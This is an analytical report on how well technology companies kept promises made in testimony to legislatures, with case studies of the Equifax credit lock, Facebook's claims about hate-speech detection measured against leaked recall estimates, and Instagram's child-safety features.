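# The track record of technology companies' pledges in legislative testimony

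## What is a pledge to a legislature, and how can its delivery be judged?

A pledge to a legislature is a statement that a company will or will not do something, in terms that someone can later check. Technology executives have made many such statements since April 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, first testified before the US Congress. They have promised software to detect harmful posts, safety features for children, limits on the use of personal data and, in recent years, careful development of artificial intelligence. Lawmakers hear these promises while deciding whether to write binding rules, so it matters whether companies keep them. Judging that takes some care, because executives at a hearing can easily make statements that sound like promises but don't commit the company to anything.

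### How a promise gets into the record

US Senate committees normally invite witnesses by letter. Most people accept, since a hearing is a chance to publicise their views, and a standing committee can send a subpoena (a legal order to appear) to anyone who declines, according to the Congressional Research Service's guide *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). Witnesses file a written statement, usually at least a day ahead, then summarise it aloud and take questions. A witness can therefore make a promise in the written statement without saying it at the hearing.

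House rules guarantee each committee member five minutes with each witness, as the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015) explains, and several Senate committees have adopted similar limits. That leaves little time to pin down a vague answer. Most committees in both chambers rarely put witnesses under oath at hearings on legislation, though a witness who lies without an oath may still be prosecuted. Oaths are more common at investigative hearings, and some House committees swear in every witness.

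Members who run out of time can send written questions, called questions for the record, which the witness answers in writing after the hearing. The Congressional Research Service notes that committees may print the answers with the transcript. The answers vary widely, though they should be the best place to find exact pledges because companies have weeks to draft them. After a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing in January 2024 with five chief executives, Facebook's parent company, Meta, returned 35 pages of answers, while the other four companies each returned between 78 and 117. These counts come from *Zuckerberg’s Failure to Respond to Congressional Questions*, by The Citizens, an advocacy group hostile to Meta. Page counts are a poor measure of candour, but the group also found that many of Meta's replies linked to old company blog posts, and that a House committee never posted the answers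 Zuckerberg gave after a 2019 hearing.

In the British House of Commons, select committees are cross-party groups of MPs that examine the work of government. According to the House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022), a committee holding an inquiry usually asks anyone with something to contribute for written evidence, questions a few chosen witnesses, and then publishes a report with recommendations. It cannot require anyone to act on that report, whereas US committees often hold hearings on bills that they can amend and send forward themselves. The government is expected to reply to a select committee's report within two months, but a company whose executive made a promise during the inquiry is not.

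Select committees also prefer to start with questions, so companies have few chances to lay out their plans in an opening statement. The Commons procedure guide, UK Parliament's *Witnesses and oral evidence*, tells MPs to use questions to draw out evidence, not to air their own views, whereas US members commonly begin with speeches. A witness who lacks an answer can offer to write later, and the committee ordinarily publishes the letter as evidence. Oaths are even rarer than in Washington. The House of Commons' *Guide for witnesses giving written or oral evidence* (2016) says that committees use them on "extremely rare occasions". Committees can formally summon people, but the power has limits. *Will they come when you do call for them?*, a Hansard Society article, recounts how Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign in the Brexit referendum, ignored a summons during an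 inquiry into "fake news".

### Promises, forecasts and descriptions

Executives mix undertakings with hopes and with descriptions of current practice, sometimes in a single answer. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of statement | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Dated deliverable | "Every account for under-16s will have a time limit by 1 March." | The state of the product on 1 March |
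| Undated promise | "We will let parents see who is messaging their children." | The product, whenever the feature appears |
| Promise of restraint | "We will not train our models on private messages." | Knowledge of what the company does internally, for as long as the promise runs |
| Forecast | "We expect software to catch most of this material within five years." | Later events |
| Statement of practice | "We delete location records after 30 days." | The facts on the day of the hearing |

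Dated deliverables, undated promises and promises of restraint are pledges. A forecast is not a pledge because the speaker commits to nothing, so a company whose forecast fails is wrong but has not broken a promise. Zuckerberg made a forecast of this kind in 2018 about software that would recognise hate speech. A statement of current practice is true or false when the witness makes it. If a company did delete records after 30 days, as its executive testified, and dropped the policy a year later, the testimony was accurate unless the executive had also said the practice would continue.

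The pledges differ in how easily an outsider can detect a failure. Anyone can see when a company misses a deadline, but if the promise had no date, the company can keep saying the work is under way. Promises not to do something are the hardest to check from outside. A single breach breaks them, yet the public learns only of breaches that leak or that an investigator finds. The absence of known breaches is therefore much weaker evidence that a company kept its word than a promised feature that anyone can use.

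### How political scientists score election promises

Researchers who study party manifestos faced the same problem decades ago and have a working method for it. In the largest comparison, *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017) followed over 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. They first identified the pledges in each manifesto, then looked for evidence that each one had been fulfilled.

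Under their definition, a pledge is a party's commitment to an action or outcome specific enough that a researcher could gather evidence and argue that it did or did not happen. Soft wording such as "we favor" can qualify if the support is unequivocal. Firm wording is not enough if the statement can't be tested. An earlier manuscript of the study, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016), gives "we will ensure that our government shows respect for families" as an example of rhetoric, because no evidence could settle whether it had happened. An executive's assurance that the company takes safety seriously is not a pledge either, for the same reason.

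Coders then mark each pledge as fully, partially or not fulfilled, using laws, ministerial decrees, budgets and secondary sources. To test how consistently people made these judgements, the team had nine researchers read part of the Canadian Conservative Party's 2008 manifesto. They found 99 pledges between them, and on average any two researchers had both identified 74 per cent of those pledges. When seven researchers judged whether parties had fulfilled 40 pledges, pairs of them agreed 93 per cent of the time. Agreeing on what had been promised was therefore harder than agreeing on whether it had happened. The 93 per cent figure somewhat overstates agreement, because all seven used evidence that a specialist on the country had already assembled, and finding that evidence can be most of the work.

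Parties kept more promises than their reputation suggests. In the manuscript's slightly smaller dataset, governing parties at least partly fulfilled 5,044 of 8,547 pledges, or 59 per cent. The British figure was 86 per cent, and the published study puts the US president's party at over 60 per cent on average. These figures count partial fulfilment as success, partly because the Italian and Spanish data did not separate it from full fulfilment. *Party Mandates and Democracy* (Naurin, Royed and Thomson), a later book from the same project, likewise reports that parties act on a majority of pledges in most countries, most of the time. Yet in 31 of 33 countries in an international survey that Thomson and colleagues cite, more people disagreed than agreed that MPs try to keep their election promises.

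Fulfilment rates depend heavily on which kinds of promise are counted. Governing parties kept 89 per cent of their pledges to leave something as it was, far above the overall rate. A company that promises to continue an existing policy has likewise committed to less than one that promises to build something, and counting both kinds together would make cautious companies look better. In the same study, 45 per cent of opposition parties' pledges in Germany were at least partly fulfilled, which shows that some promises come true without much help from the people who made them. A feature that appears after a hearing is therefore not necessarily a result of it.

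Sharing power made the largest difference to whether parties fulfilled their pledges. The odds of fulfilment for a party in a coalition were about a third of those for a party governing alone with a majority. A technology company deciding what to put in its own product is closer to the party governing alone, so it has fewer excuses for not delivering. The comparison is weaker when delivery depends on suppliers, rivals or regulators.

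### Five questions about delivery

Full, partial and unfulfilled are coarse grades for a product. "Partial" could describe a tool that arrived two years late, one that only Americans could use, or one that crashed. Five separate questions keep these apart:

- Does the promised thing exist?
- Did it arrive on time, if the company gave a date?
- Does it cover the people, products and places that the promise covered?
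- Does it work when people use it?
- Is it still there years later, on the same terms?

All five concern output, the promised thing itself. Outcome is whether the harm that prompted the promise fell. A parental control can arrive on the promised day and work perfectly, yet have little effect on that harm because almost no parents switch it on. Companies usually promise outputs because they can control them, while legislators usually care about outcomes. A fair verdict is based on what the company promised, with the outcome reported separately, since harm can also rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the company.

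### A worked example: the Equifax credit lock

Equifax is one of the three big US credit bureaus, which collect records of people's borrowing and supply them to lenders. In 2017 hackers stole personal data on more than 145 million Americans from its systems. Its former chief executive, Richard Smith, appeared before a House subcommittee on 3 October 2017, a week after retiring. The chairman noted that Equifax had assured members that Smith could speak for it on the remedies. The printed record, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Oversight of the Equifax Data Breach* (2019), shows no oath before Smith's opening statement. There he promised that from 31 January 2018 a new service would let "all consumers" lock and unlock their credit files, "for free for life". Most new lenders cannot see a locked file, which makes it harder for a thief to borrow in someone else's name.

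Equifax's pledge is easier to test than most promises to a legislature because it specified a date, a price, a function and a duration. It was also fairly safe to make, because it repeated an existing plan. Smith's prepared testimony described the tool as "under development for months", and the company had already announced it publicly on 27 September.

Equifax delivered the service on the promised day. On 31 January 2018 it announced Lock & Alert, which was free for life to US consumers aged 18 or over who had an Equifax credit report (Equifax, 2018).

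It is less clear whether the service had the promised scope. The pledge covered "all consumers", but only adults could use the service. It also locked only the Equifax file, leaving a person's records at the other two bureaus open. Smith had not promised to lock those, and the prepared testimony referred to "the Equifax credit file" when describing an existing lock, but a listener could easily have thought his spoken words covered the other bureaus too. Fortune (2017) pointed out days before the hearing that the offer dealt with a third of the problem, and at the hearing Representative Frank Pallone called a lock at a single bureau "almost useless".

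Early users had mixed results with the app. Engadget's *The only thing Equifax's new credit app locks is itself* (2018) relayed reports of trouble from the New York Times and the technology site Ars Technica; the Times's tester gave up after the lock stalled five times in a row. In *How and Why to Use the Equifax Free Credit Lock App*, the personal finance writer Bev O'Shea reported that some people signed up easily while others got repeated error messages. When Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, tried the app, it locked and unlocked a file within seconds. These are the experiences of a few testers, none of whom measured how often the app failed. They are more consistent with a bad launch followed by repairs than with a product that never worked.

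Consumers could already ask for a security freeze, which closes a credit file in much the same way as the lock Smith promised but carried protections under state law. Consumer Reports found that the contract for the lock disclaimed all liability and did not guarantee that the lock would work. Equifax answered that federal regulators could still take action against it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told consumers that a lock's protection depended on their agreement with the bureau and might change over time. Because Smith had promised a lock and not a freeze, the criticism of its terms concerns the value of his promise more than how Equifax kept it.

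Equifax has kept the lock free so far. Its *Lock & Alert Agreement and Terms of Use* (2023) lets the company modify the service but states that the ability to lock a file for free will not change, with an exception if new laws make the service impractical. In July 2026 the product page, *It's about you*, still offered the lock free for life. It has been free for eight and a half years, though nobody can yet confirm "for life". Freezes, meanwhile, have become free and federally regulated, so the lock's only remaining advantage is convenience.

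A coder using the election method would probably mark this pledge as fulfilled, and that would be fair. But even a flawless, widely used lock could not have cut identity theft by much. According to Consumer Reports, only 12 per cent of identity theft at the time involved new accounts, the kind a lock can hinder, and Equifax held only one of the three main credit files. To measure the lock's effect, a researcher would have to compare fraud among people who enrolled with fraud among similar people who did not. That would be difficult because people who enrol are probably more careful to begin with.

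### Why the known cases cannot give a success rate

The election researchers could give a percentage because they listed the pledges in each manifesto before checking whether they were kept. No comparable list of companies' pledges to legislatures appears to exist. The available cases are those that drew attention, mostly because something went wrong. Some collections are selective by design. *The need for increased scrutiny ahead of Senate's first AI Insight Forum* (2023), a memo from the advocacy group Accountable Tech, lists what it calls "a history of broken promises" by Google, Facebook and OpenAI to argue against self-regulation. Even if all its examples are accurate, the memo cannot show how often companies break their pledges, because it includes only broken ones.

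News coverage can make companies seem to break their pledges far more often than they do. Suppose companies make 1,000 pledges and keep 900. If reporters write about half of the broken ones and 2 per cent of the kept ones, the public hears of 50 broken pledges and 18 kept ones. Nearly three-quarters of the known cases are then broken pledges, although the true rate is one in ten.

The bias can also favor companies. Equifax issued a press release on the day it kept its promise, but companies do not announce commitments they have quietly dropped. Minor promises, such as an offer to send a senator some figures, may lapse unnoticed. The record is also incomplete. When the House committee printed the Equifax hearing in 2019, it noted that it had received no reply to its written questions to Smith. Because errors are possible in both directions, the documented cases can show how promises fail and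 which kinds are easiest to check, but they cannot be added up to give an overall rate.

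## Did automated detection of harmful content arrive as promised?

Mark Zuckerberg testified before a joint hearing of the Senate's Judiciary and Commerce committees on 10 April 2018, after news that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. Much of the hearing concerned privacy, and Zuckerberg promised to investigate outside apps that had collected data in bulk. Senator John Thune asked how Facebook distinguished hate speech from legitimate political argument. Zuckerberg's answer contained a pledge, a statement of practice and a forecast.

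Zuckerberg explained that Facebook had long waited for users to report a post before anyone looked at it. The company was now building software to find some kinds of bad content first and pass them to human reviewers. In the transcript that the US Congress published, he made three claims about this work:

- By the end of 2018, Facebook would have "more than 20,000 people working on security and content review".
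- AI systems already flagged 99 per cent of the "ISIS and al-Qaida content that we take down" before "any human sees it".
- On hate speech, he was "optimistic" that Facebook would have AI tools within five to ten years that could handle some of the "linguistic nuances" and flag posts more accurately. He added that "today, we are just not there on that".

The staffing figure is a pledge with a deadline, and the 99 per cent figure is a statement of practice. The remark about hate speech is a fairly modest forecast, since Zuckerberg spoke of only some of the nuances, and of flagging posts rather than removing them without human help.

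The legal scholar Evelyn Douek noted in *Zuckerberg's New Hate Speech Plan* (2018) that no member of Congress seriously challenged the forecast, although representatives of the big platforms had told a conference a few months earlier that they still needed people to judge context. She also pointed out that deciding what counts as hate speech is a value judgement, however good the software. A detection system can therefore be accurate only in the sense that it applies the company's rules as the company's reviewers would.

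### The hiring pledge

Facebook appears to have kept the staffing pledge, though it is harder to confirm that it met the deadline. Zuckerberg's written statement gave a starting figure of about 15,000. In a November 2020 post on the company's website, *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*, Arcadiy Kantor reported more than 35,000 people working on safety and security. That is well above the target, but the count was published almost two years after the deadline, and "safety and security" may include jobs that "security and content review" did not.

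A headcount also leaves out which languages the reviewers could read. UN investigators had accused Facebook of facilitating violence in Myanmar by helping hate speech spread. Zuckerberg told Congress that the company would hire dozens more Burmese-language reviewers, but Douek doubted that this could be enough.

### The claim about terrorist propaganda

The 99 per cent figure is a proactive rate, the share of removed content that Facebook found before a user reported it. It does not measure how much propaganda stayed up. Listeners could easily miss this. Even Douek, who was sceptical of the claim, paraphrased it as 99 per cent of all Islamic State and al-Qaeda content on Facebook.

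Critics attacked the claim at once. In the House, Representative Susan Brooks showed Zuckerberg terrorist pages that people had found on the site in the previous week. The Counter Extremism Project, a campaign group, rejected his account outright in *CEP On Facebook Senate Hearing*. The pages still on the site showed that his claim was less reassuring than it sounded, but they could not disprove it, because it covered only pages that Facebook had taken down.

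The measure does not support his words "before any human sees it". Facebook counts a detection as proactive if its systems flag the post before a user reports it, and many people may have seen the post by then. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* gives a proactive rate for terrorist propaganda in the last quarter of 2021 of 97.7 per cent on Facebook, which is close to his earlier figure, but 79.5 per cent on Instagram. Both rates cover all terrorist propaganda, not only that of the two groups Zuckerberg named.

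In 2017 and 2018 the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee tested YouTube directly by checking whether it had removed a propaganda video by National Action, a neo-Nazi group that the British government had banned. The committee kept checking because the video, or a copy of it, was still online. A known video is among the easiest things for software to detect because a program can compare each upload with a stored digital fingerprint without understanding the content, although it may miss an edited copy. The checks therefore suggested weak follow-through more than missing technology, but they could not show how much other extremist material YouTube had missed.

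### Facebook's published figures on hate speech

By Facebook's own numbers, its software for finding hate speech improved very quickly. The table combines figures from Kantor, AdExchanger's *The amount of hate speech Facebook found on its platform doubled*, Guy Rosen's 2021 company post *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, and Meta's report on its internal controls.

| Period | Proactive rate | Prevalence (share of content views) |
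|---|---|---|
| October to December 2017 | 23.6% | Not published |
| January to March 2020 | 88.8% | Not published |
| April to June 2020 | 95% | Not published |
| July to September 2020 | About 95% | 0.10–0.11% |
| Latest report as of October 2021 | Over 97% | About 0.05% |
| October to December 2021 | 95.9% | 0.02–0.03% |

Prevalence is the share of content views that go to rule-breaking content. Facebook estimates it by having reviewers label the content in a sample of views. At least two people judge each item, and a third decides if they disagree. The company first published the figure for hate speech in November 2020, so outsiders have no baseline from April 2018, when Zuckerberg made his forecast.

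Some of the improvement was real. Between the first and second quarters of 2020, the amount of hate speech that Facebook acted on roughly doubled, while the proactive rate rose from 88.8 to 95 per cent. If first-quarter removals are set at 100, about 11 began with a user's report. The second quarter then had about 200 removals, of which about 10 began with a report. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from software.

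### The estimates that leaked in 2021

Facebook's employees had meanwhile made much lower estimates of recall, the share of all rule-breaking content that the company finds. Frances Haugen, a data scientist who left the company in May 2021, had copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research. The Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents that autumn, and Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* reprinted the opening of one article. In a note from mid-2019, a senior engineer estimated that automated systems removed posts that made up 2 per cent of the views of hate speech. The engineer thought that Facebook would struggle to exceed 10 to 20 per cent in the short to medium term without a major change of strategy, and that it might never have a model that caught even a majority of harms in sensitive areas.

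In March 2021 another team put the share at 3 to 5 per cent of views of hate speech, and at 0.6 per cent of content that broke the rules on violence and incitement. CBS News' *Whistleblower* quotes one internal study as saying "we may action as little as 3-5% of hate". "May" and "as little as" suggest the low end of an uncertain range, but other documents also support a low figure. Haugen's lawyers cited one of them in complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. According to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, that document put deletions below 5 per cent of all hate speech posted and called even that optimistic. The lawyers argued that Facebook had misled investors, partly through its testimony to Congress.

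Detection was worse in some places than these overall numbers indicate. CBS News reported one researcher's estimate that Facebook caught less than 1 per cent of hate speech in Afghanistan. According to another internal document, much anti-Muslim material went unflagged because Facebook lacked Hindi and Bengali classifiers, which are programs trained on labelled examples to sort content into categories. In 2018 Zuckerberg had named language as one reason why hate speech was hard for software to detect, so these gaps were in the area where the forecast most depended on progress.

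### How a 97 per cent rate fits with 4 per cent recall

The published and leaked figures are compatible because they divide by different totals. Suppose users publish 1,000 posts that break the rules. Facebook removes 40 of them, of which its software found 39 and a user reported one.

- The proactive rate is 39 ÷ 40, or 97.5 per cent.
- Recall is 40 ÷ 1,000, or 4 per cent.

The proactive rate leaves out the 960 posts that the company missed. If there were 10,000 bad posts instead of 1,000 and the company caught no more of them, the proactive rate would still be 97.5 per cent, but recall would be 0.4 per cent.

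The example is only an illustration, because the main internal estimate counted views, not posts, and the difference could matter a good deal. A post seen by a million people counts far more than one seen by ten. If the estimate includes only views that took place, it also largely leaves out posts that software deletes within seconds, because almost no one has time to see them.

A company can even raise its proactive rate by doing less. The documents that the Wall Street Journal reviewed show that in 2019 Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. The newspaper reported that this inflated the apparent success of the technology in Facebook's public statistics. Invented figures show how:

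| | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rules | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Removals that began with software | 39 | 39 |
| Removals that began with a user's report | 61 | 1 |
| Proactive rate | 39% | 97.5% |
| Recall | 10% | 4% |

The software in this example is equally good in both columns, but the proactive rate more than doubles while the company removes less than half as much. The leaked material, as reported, does not show how much of the real rise from 23.6 per cent happened this way. It can't have been all of it, because removals doubled in 2020.

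### Facebook's answer: judge us by prevalence

Rosen, then Facebook's vice-president of integrity, rejected the charge that the company had misrepresented its progress. He conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and argued that prevalence was the right test because it measures how much hate speech people see. When software suspected that a post was hate speech but wasn't sure, Facebook could show it to fewer people or stop recommending the group it came from, instead of removing it. Rosen also defended a high threshold for automatic deletion, since a lower one would remove more posts by people describing or condemning abuse they had suffered.

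That argument is reasonable, and it helps explain how prevalence could halve in three quarters while removals covered such a small share of the problem. Prevalence is also closer to a measure of outcomes than a count of deletions is. A company that deletes few harmful posts but keeps almost everyone from seeing the rest may do more good than one that deletes many after they have spread.

Prevalence has weaknesses too. At 0.05 per cent, someone who views 200 items a day would see hate speech about once every ten days on average. Members of a targeted minority, or users in a country where Facebook has no working classifier, could see far more without much effect on the global figure. Prevalence can also fall because people watch more harmless videos, which increases total views. It is also a poor measure of flagging accuracy, the subject of Zuckerberg's forecast. Judging accuracy requires both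 recall and precision (the share of removals that were correct).

Neither Rosen's post nor Facebook's statement for CBS News' *Internal Facebook documents detail how misinformation spreads to users* offered a different estimate of recall. The statement called the company's effort the most comprehensive of any major consumer technology firm. The internal study partly supported this claim, describing Facebook as "the best in the world at it" in the same sentence as the 3 to 5 per cent estimate.

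### What EY's assessment covered

Rosen's post also promised an independent audit by the accounting firm EY. Facebook kept that promise, which it had made to the public and not to a legislature. EY signed its report on 6 May 2022, and Meta published it with the management statement that EY had examined.

EY examined whether Meta had effective internal controls over the preparation of its enforcement report at the end of 2021, and whether the company had calculated the figures for the last quarter of that year according to its own stated definitions. It found Meta's assertions on both points fairly stated "in all material respects". This gives readers some reason to believe that the 95.9 per cent proactive rate for hate speech was not a clerical error or an invention.

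EY gave no opinion on Meta's enforcement policies, or on how well Meta identified, labelled and acted on content that broke them. Its procedures also did not cover the appendix in which Meta described its methods, including the sampling behind prevalence. The five metrics were prevalence, the proactive rate, and the amounts of content that Meta acted on, that users appealed and that Meta restored. None of them measured recall, the share of violating content that Meta caught. EY could therefore have reached the same conclusion whether Meta was catching 4 per cent of hate speech or 90 per cent. Testing recall would have required independently labelling a sample of the content that Meta had left up.

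The assessment was still useful, because having accountants check the work would have made it harder for a company to miscount in its own favor. But it addressed a narrower question than the one Haugen had raised. In 2021 Facebook described it as opening its books to an auditor, which could leave the impression that the auditor would check the content moderation itself.

### Less scanning from January 2025

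In January 2025 Meta reversed part of the approach that Zuckerberg had described to the Senate. It would keep scanning for illegal and high-severity material but rely more on users' reports for less severe violations. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company made the change because it had been removing millions of items a day and estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Meta switched off some automated systems while it worked on them and required stronger evidence before others could remove a post. By its own count, mistakes in the United States fell by half.

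Those errors are relevant to the 2018 forecast because Zuckerberg had told Thune that hate speech enforcement had "a higher error rate than I am happy with". They also show how poorly Meta's earlier statistics had measured accuracy. In the last quarter of 2021 Facebook acted on 17.4 million pieces of hate speech and restored 293,000, or under 2 per cent. If the error rate in 2021 was similar to the 2024 rate, which covered all kinds of content, the restored posts were a small share of the mistakes.

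Meta's retreat on content moderation sharply cut enforcement against hate speech. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports 3.4 million hateful-conduct removals on Facebook and Instagram in the first quarter of 2025. The two platforms had acted on 21.2 million pieces in the last quarter of 2021, about six times as many. Rule changes account for some of the difference. Meta had rewritten its hate speech policy to allow some posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

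Meta reported that prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation, with small rises on Facebook in bullying and in violent and graphic content. The figures may be accurate, but the new rules make them hard to interpret. If 10 of every 10,000 views show content that breaks the rules, and the company then permits half of that content, prevalence falls to 5 in 10,000 even though people see what they saw before. SMEX, a digital rights group, argued on similar grounds that the early 2025 figures probably did not reflect conditions on the platforms.

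A 2026 count of abusive comments aimed at US lawmakers, by the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, gives a worse picture for that group of targets. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that the center found about 6,900 hateful comments before Meta's moderation change and more than 30,000 after it, while bullying and harassment rose from 15,700 comments to 39,900. Meta replied that hateful conduct had not become more prevalent during 2025, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Comments about a few hundred politicians are a tiny part of what billions of users see, so the center and Meta could both be right. A raw count can also grow because people are commenting more, and the center may define hate differently from Meta.

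### Language models take over the reviewing

The technology improved a great deal while Meta was scanning less. Older moderation software typically used separate classifiers for each rule, and often for each language, and each classifier was trained on many labelled examples. A large language model has already learned from text in many languages, so a company can train it on the written policy and ask whether a post breaks the policy. The model can take the surrounding words into account, which makes irony, code words and quoted slurs easier to handle.

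Meta said in May 2025 that it was testing such models on its rules and beginning to see them outperform humans in select policy areas. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a test in which the models beat both the existing automation and human review at spotting fake celebrity accounts, though impersonation is a rather different problem from hate speech. In March 2026 Meta (2026) claimed that its newer systems could work in languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and could adapt quickly to regional slang, emoji meanings and code words. These are close to the "linguistic nuances" of the 2018 testimony.

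By November 2026, the company's latest tests showed its new systems making 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and finding 10 per cent more real violations, according to a statement quoted by Maggie Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. The 10 per cent is a relative gain, so if human reviewers catch 50 of 100 violations, the software catches 55, and if they catch 10, it catches 11. The statement did not include the share that human reviewers caught or results by language.

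Meta employees gave the Guardian a much less favourable account, which Harrison Dupré's article summarises. They described systems that often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. They said some remaining teams had half or two-thirds of their former staff, and users had more trouble getting mistakes corrected. Their complaints are anecdotal, whereas Meta's figures come from tests. But an average can hide poor results in smaller languages, and even with a good model, users can be poorly served if nobody is left to handle difficult appeals.

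The staff cuts also bear on the old hiring pledge. Citing the Financial Times, iFeng's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) reported in June that language models had already replaced people for about half of review requests that year. Meta hoped to pass 90 per cent for certain content formats by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). None of this breaks the 2018 promise, which was to reach 20,000 people and gave senators no assurance about how long those people would stay.

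Meta's most recent *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which covers the first half of the year, gives precision of about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake. The prevalence of violating content was steady in most areas. Adult nudity fell from 0.10–0.11 per cent of views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08 per cent, and Meta credited language models with closing gaps in enforcement. Violent and graphic content rose on both platforms, which Meta attributed to world events.

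These numbers should be read with some care because Meta has begun to change how it measures prevalence. Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, that it would use AI tools in the measurement from its next reports. If similar models both moderate the platform and label the sample, they may miss the same harmful posts, which would then be counted as harmless. Meta could guard against this by having people check part of the sample.

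### Was the forecast right?

Zuckerberg's forecast of five to ten years meant some time between April 2023 and April 2028. He was right about what the technology can do. Software can now interpret a good deal of the context and slang that defeated it in 2018, in far more languages, and in Meta's tests it makes fewer mistakes than human reviewers. The employees' complaints show that it still fails in some cases, but he had predicted only that tools could handle some of the nuances. His forecast has also held up better than a senior engineer's doubt in 2019 that a model would ever catch most harms in sensitive areas, though without a current recall figure nobody outside Meta can tell whether one now does.

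Meta now uses language models widely, and they have measurably reduced the amount of nudity that people see on Facebook. There is no comparable sign of progress on hate speech. When Meta narrowed its automated scanning in 2025, it was already testing language models on its rules, but it chose to wait for users to report lesser violations, much as Facebook had done in its early years. It had a serious reason, because its older systems were making so many mistakes. More accurate models weaken that reason, but Zuckerberg never told the Senate that Facebook would use better tools to look for more hate speech. His forecast would be fulfilled if Meta had software in 2028 that recognised nearly all hate speech, even if the company still acted mainly on users' reports.

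## Were the promised child-safety features built, and did they work?

Safety features for children are easier to check than detection software, because anyone who opens an account can look for them. Instagram, which Meta owns, met the two target dates it gave the US Senate in December 2021. But outside researchers who tested its safety tools in 2025 rated nearly two-thirds of them missing or ineffective, including several that the company had described to senators.

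Technology companies made the 2021 promises at a series of hearings after the press began publishing internal Facebook research that Frances Haugen had copied. Antigone Davis, Facebook's global head of safety, testified before the Senate's consumer protection subcommittee in September. Snap, TikTok and YouTube testified later that autumn, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified on 8 December.

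### What Instagram promised in December 2021

In the printed record of his testimony, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2024), Mosseri promised under oath that Instagram would launch its first parental controls in March 2022. Parents would be able to see and limit how much time their children spent on the app. He made a softer commitment to a chronological feed, which shows posts in the order people published them instead of an order chosen by an algorithm, saying he was "targeting the first quarter" of 2022. Instagram released both in March 2022.

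Other promises had no date. The table compares four of Mosseri's statements with test results published in Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025). Fairplay is a US group that campaigns for children's safety online.

| What Mosseri told the Senate | Launched | Condition in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Parental controls would arrive in March 2022 | March 2022 | Available, but did not show parents a child's secondary accounts |
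| A chronological feed would arrive in early 2022, if work went to plan | March 2022 | Not tested |
| Instagram would nudge people who dwelt on one topic towards others | June 2022 | Testers could not trigger the nudges |
| Instagram would prompt teenagers to turn on Take a Break, a new reminder to close the app | December 2021 | No prompts appeared, and the feature seemed to be gone |

Meta released Take a Break on time, but the feature did not last. Meta still publicly listed it among its safety tools when the testers looked for it in 2025.

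One of Mosseri's statements about Instagram's existing practices was partly wrong when he made it. He said in his written testimony that Instagram gave everyone under 16 in the United States a private account by default. Senator Marsha Blackburn's staff had just created an account for an imaginary 15-year-old, and it was public. Mosseri explained that the default worked in the phone apps but that Instagram had "missed that on the web", and he promised to correct it quickly. Instagram's managers had apparently not noticed the error, since Mosseri learned of it only that morning.

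Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said that Snap, TikTok and YouTube had all committed to opening their algorithms, internal research and data on young users to independent researchers. Mosseri made a narrower commitment, promising "meaningful access to data" so that outsiders could design their own studies. He told Senator Ted Cruz that in many cases Meta no longer had the data behind its leaked research because it had deleted them under its retention rules. Nobody defined "meaningful", so it would be hard to show that Meta had broken the promise. In 2025 Fairplay made a more specific request, asking for Meta to publish a new study of how often people exploit the weaknesses in Instagram's safety tools, along with the study's questions, methods and anonymised data.

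Mosseri's largest idea was a proposal rather than a pledge. He wanted an industry body to set standards for checking ages, designing apps for teenagers and building parental controls. Companies would have to meet the standards to earn some of their protection under Section 230, the law that shields websites from most liability for what users post. Blumenthal objected that a body run by the industry was no substitute for an independent one. Mosseri replied that policymakers would approve the standards and that regulators could judge compliance. He agreed that "without enforcement, it is just words". Instagram could not have delivered the important part, the link to Section 230, without an act of Congress.

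Mosseri also repeatedly told senators that he would get back to them. Senator Ben Ray Luján had asked another Facebook witness for moderation figures broken down by language and received nothing. Mosseri promised to personally make sure Luján got a prompt answer. The printed record lists written answers to three senators but none to Luján, though Meta may have replied to him directly.

### Davis's "investing heavily" and Clegg's request for engineers

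Davis had told the same subcommittee that children's safety was an area where "we are investing heavily". Internal emails that Senator Blumenthal read from at a January 2024 hearing gave a different impression. His office published the exchange in a release titled *Blumenthal to Meta CEO*.

On 28 August 2021, weeks before Davis testified, the company's head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, wrote that its work on well-being was "being held back by a lack of investment". He said the company was not on track on subjects including problematic use, bullying and self-harm. Clegg asked Mark Zuckerberg for 45 to 84 more engineers, but an assistant to Clegg later wrote that the request had "lost out to the various other pressures and priorities". Blumenthal concluded that Davis's testimony was untrue.

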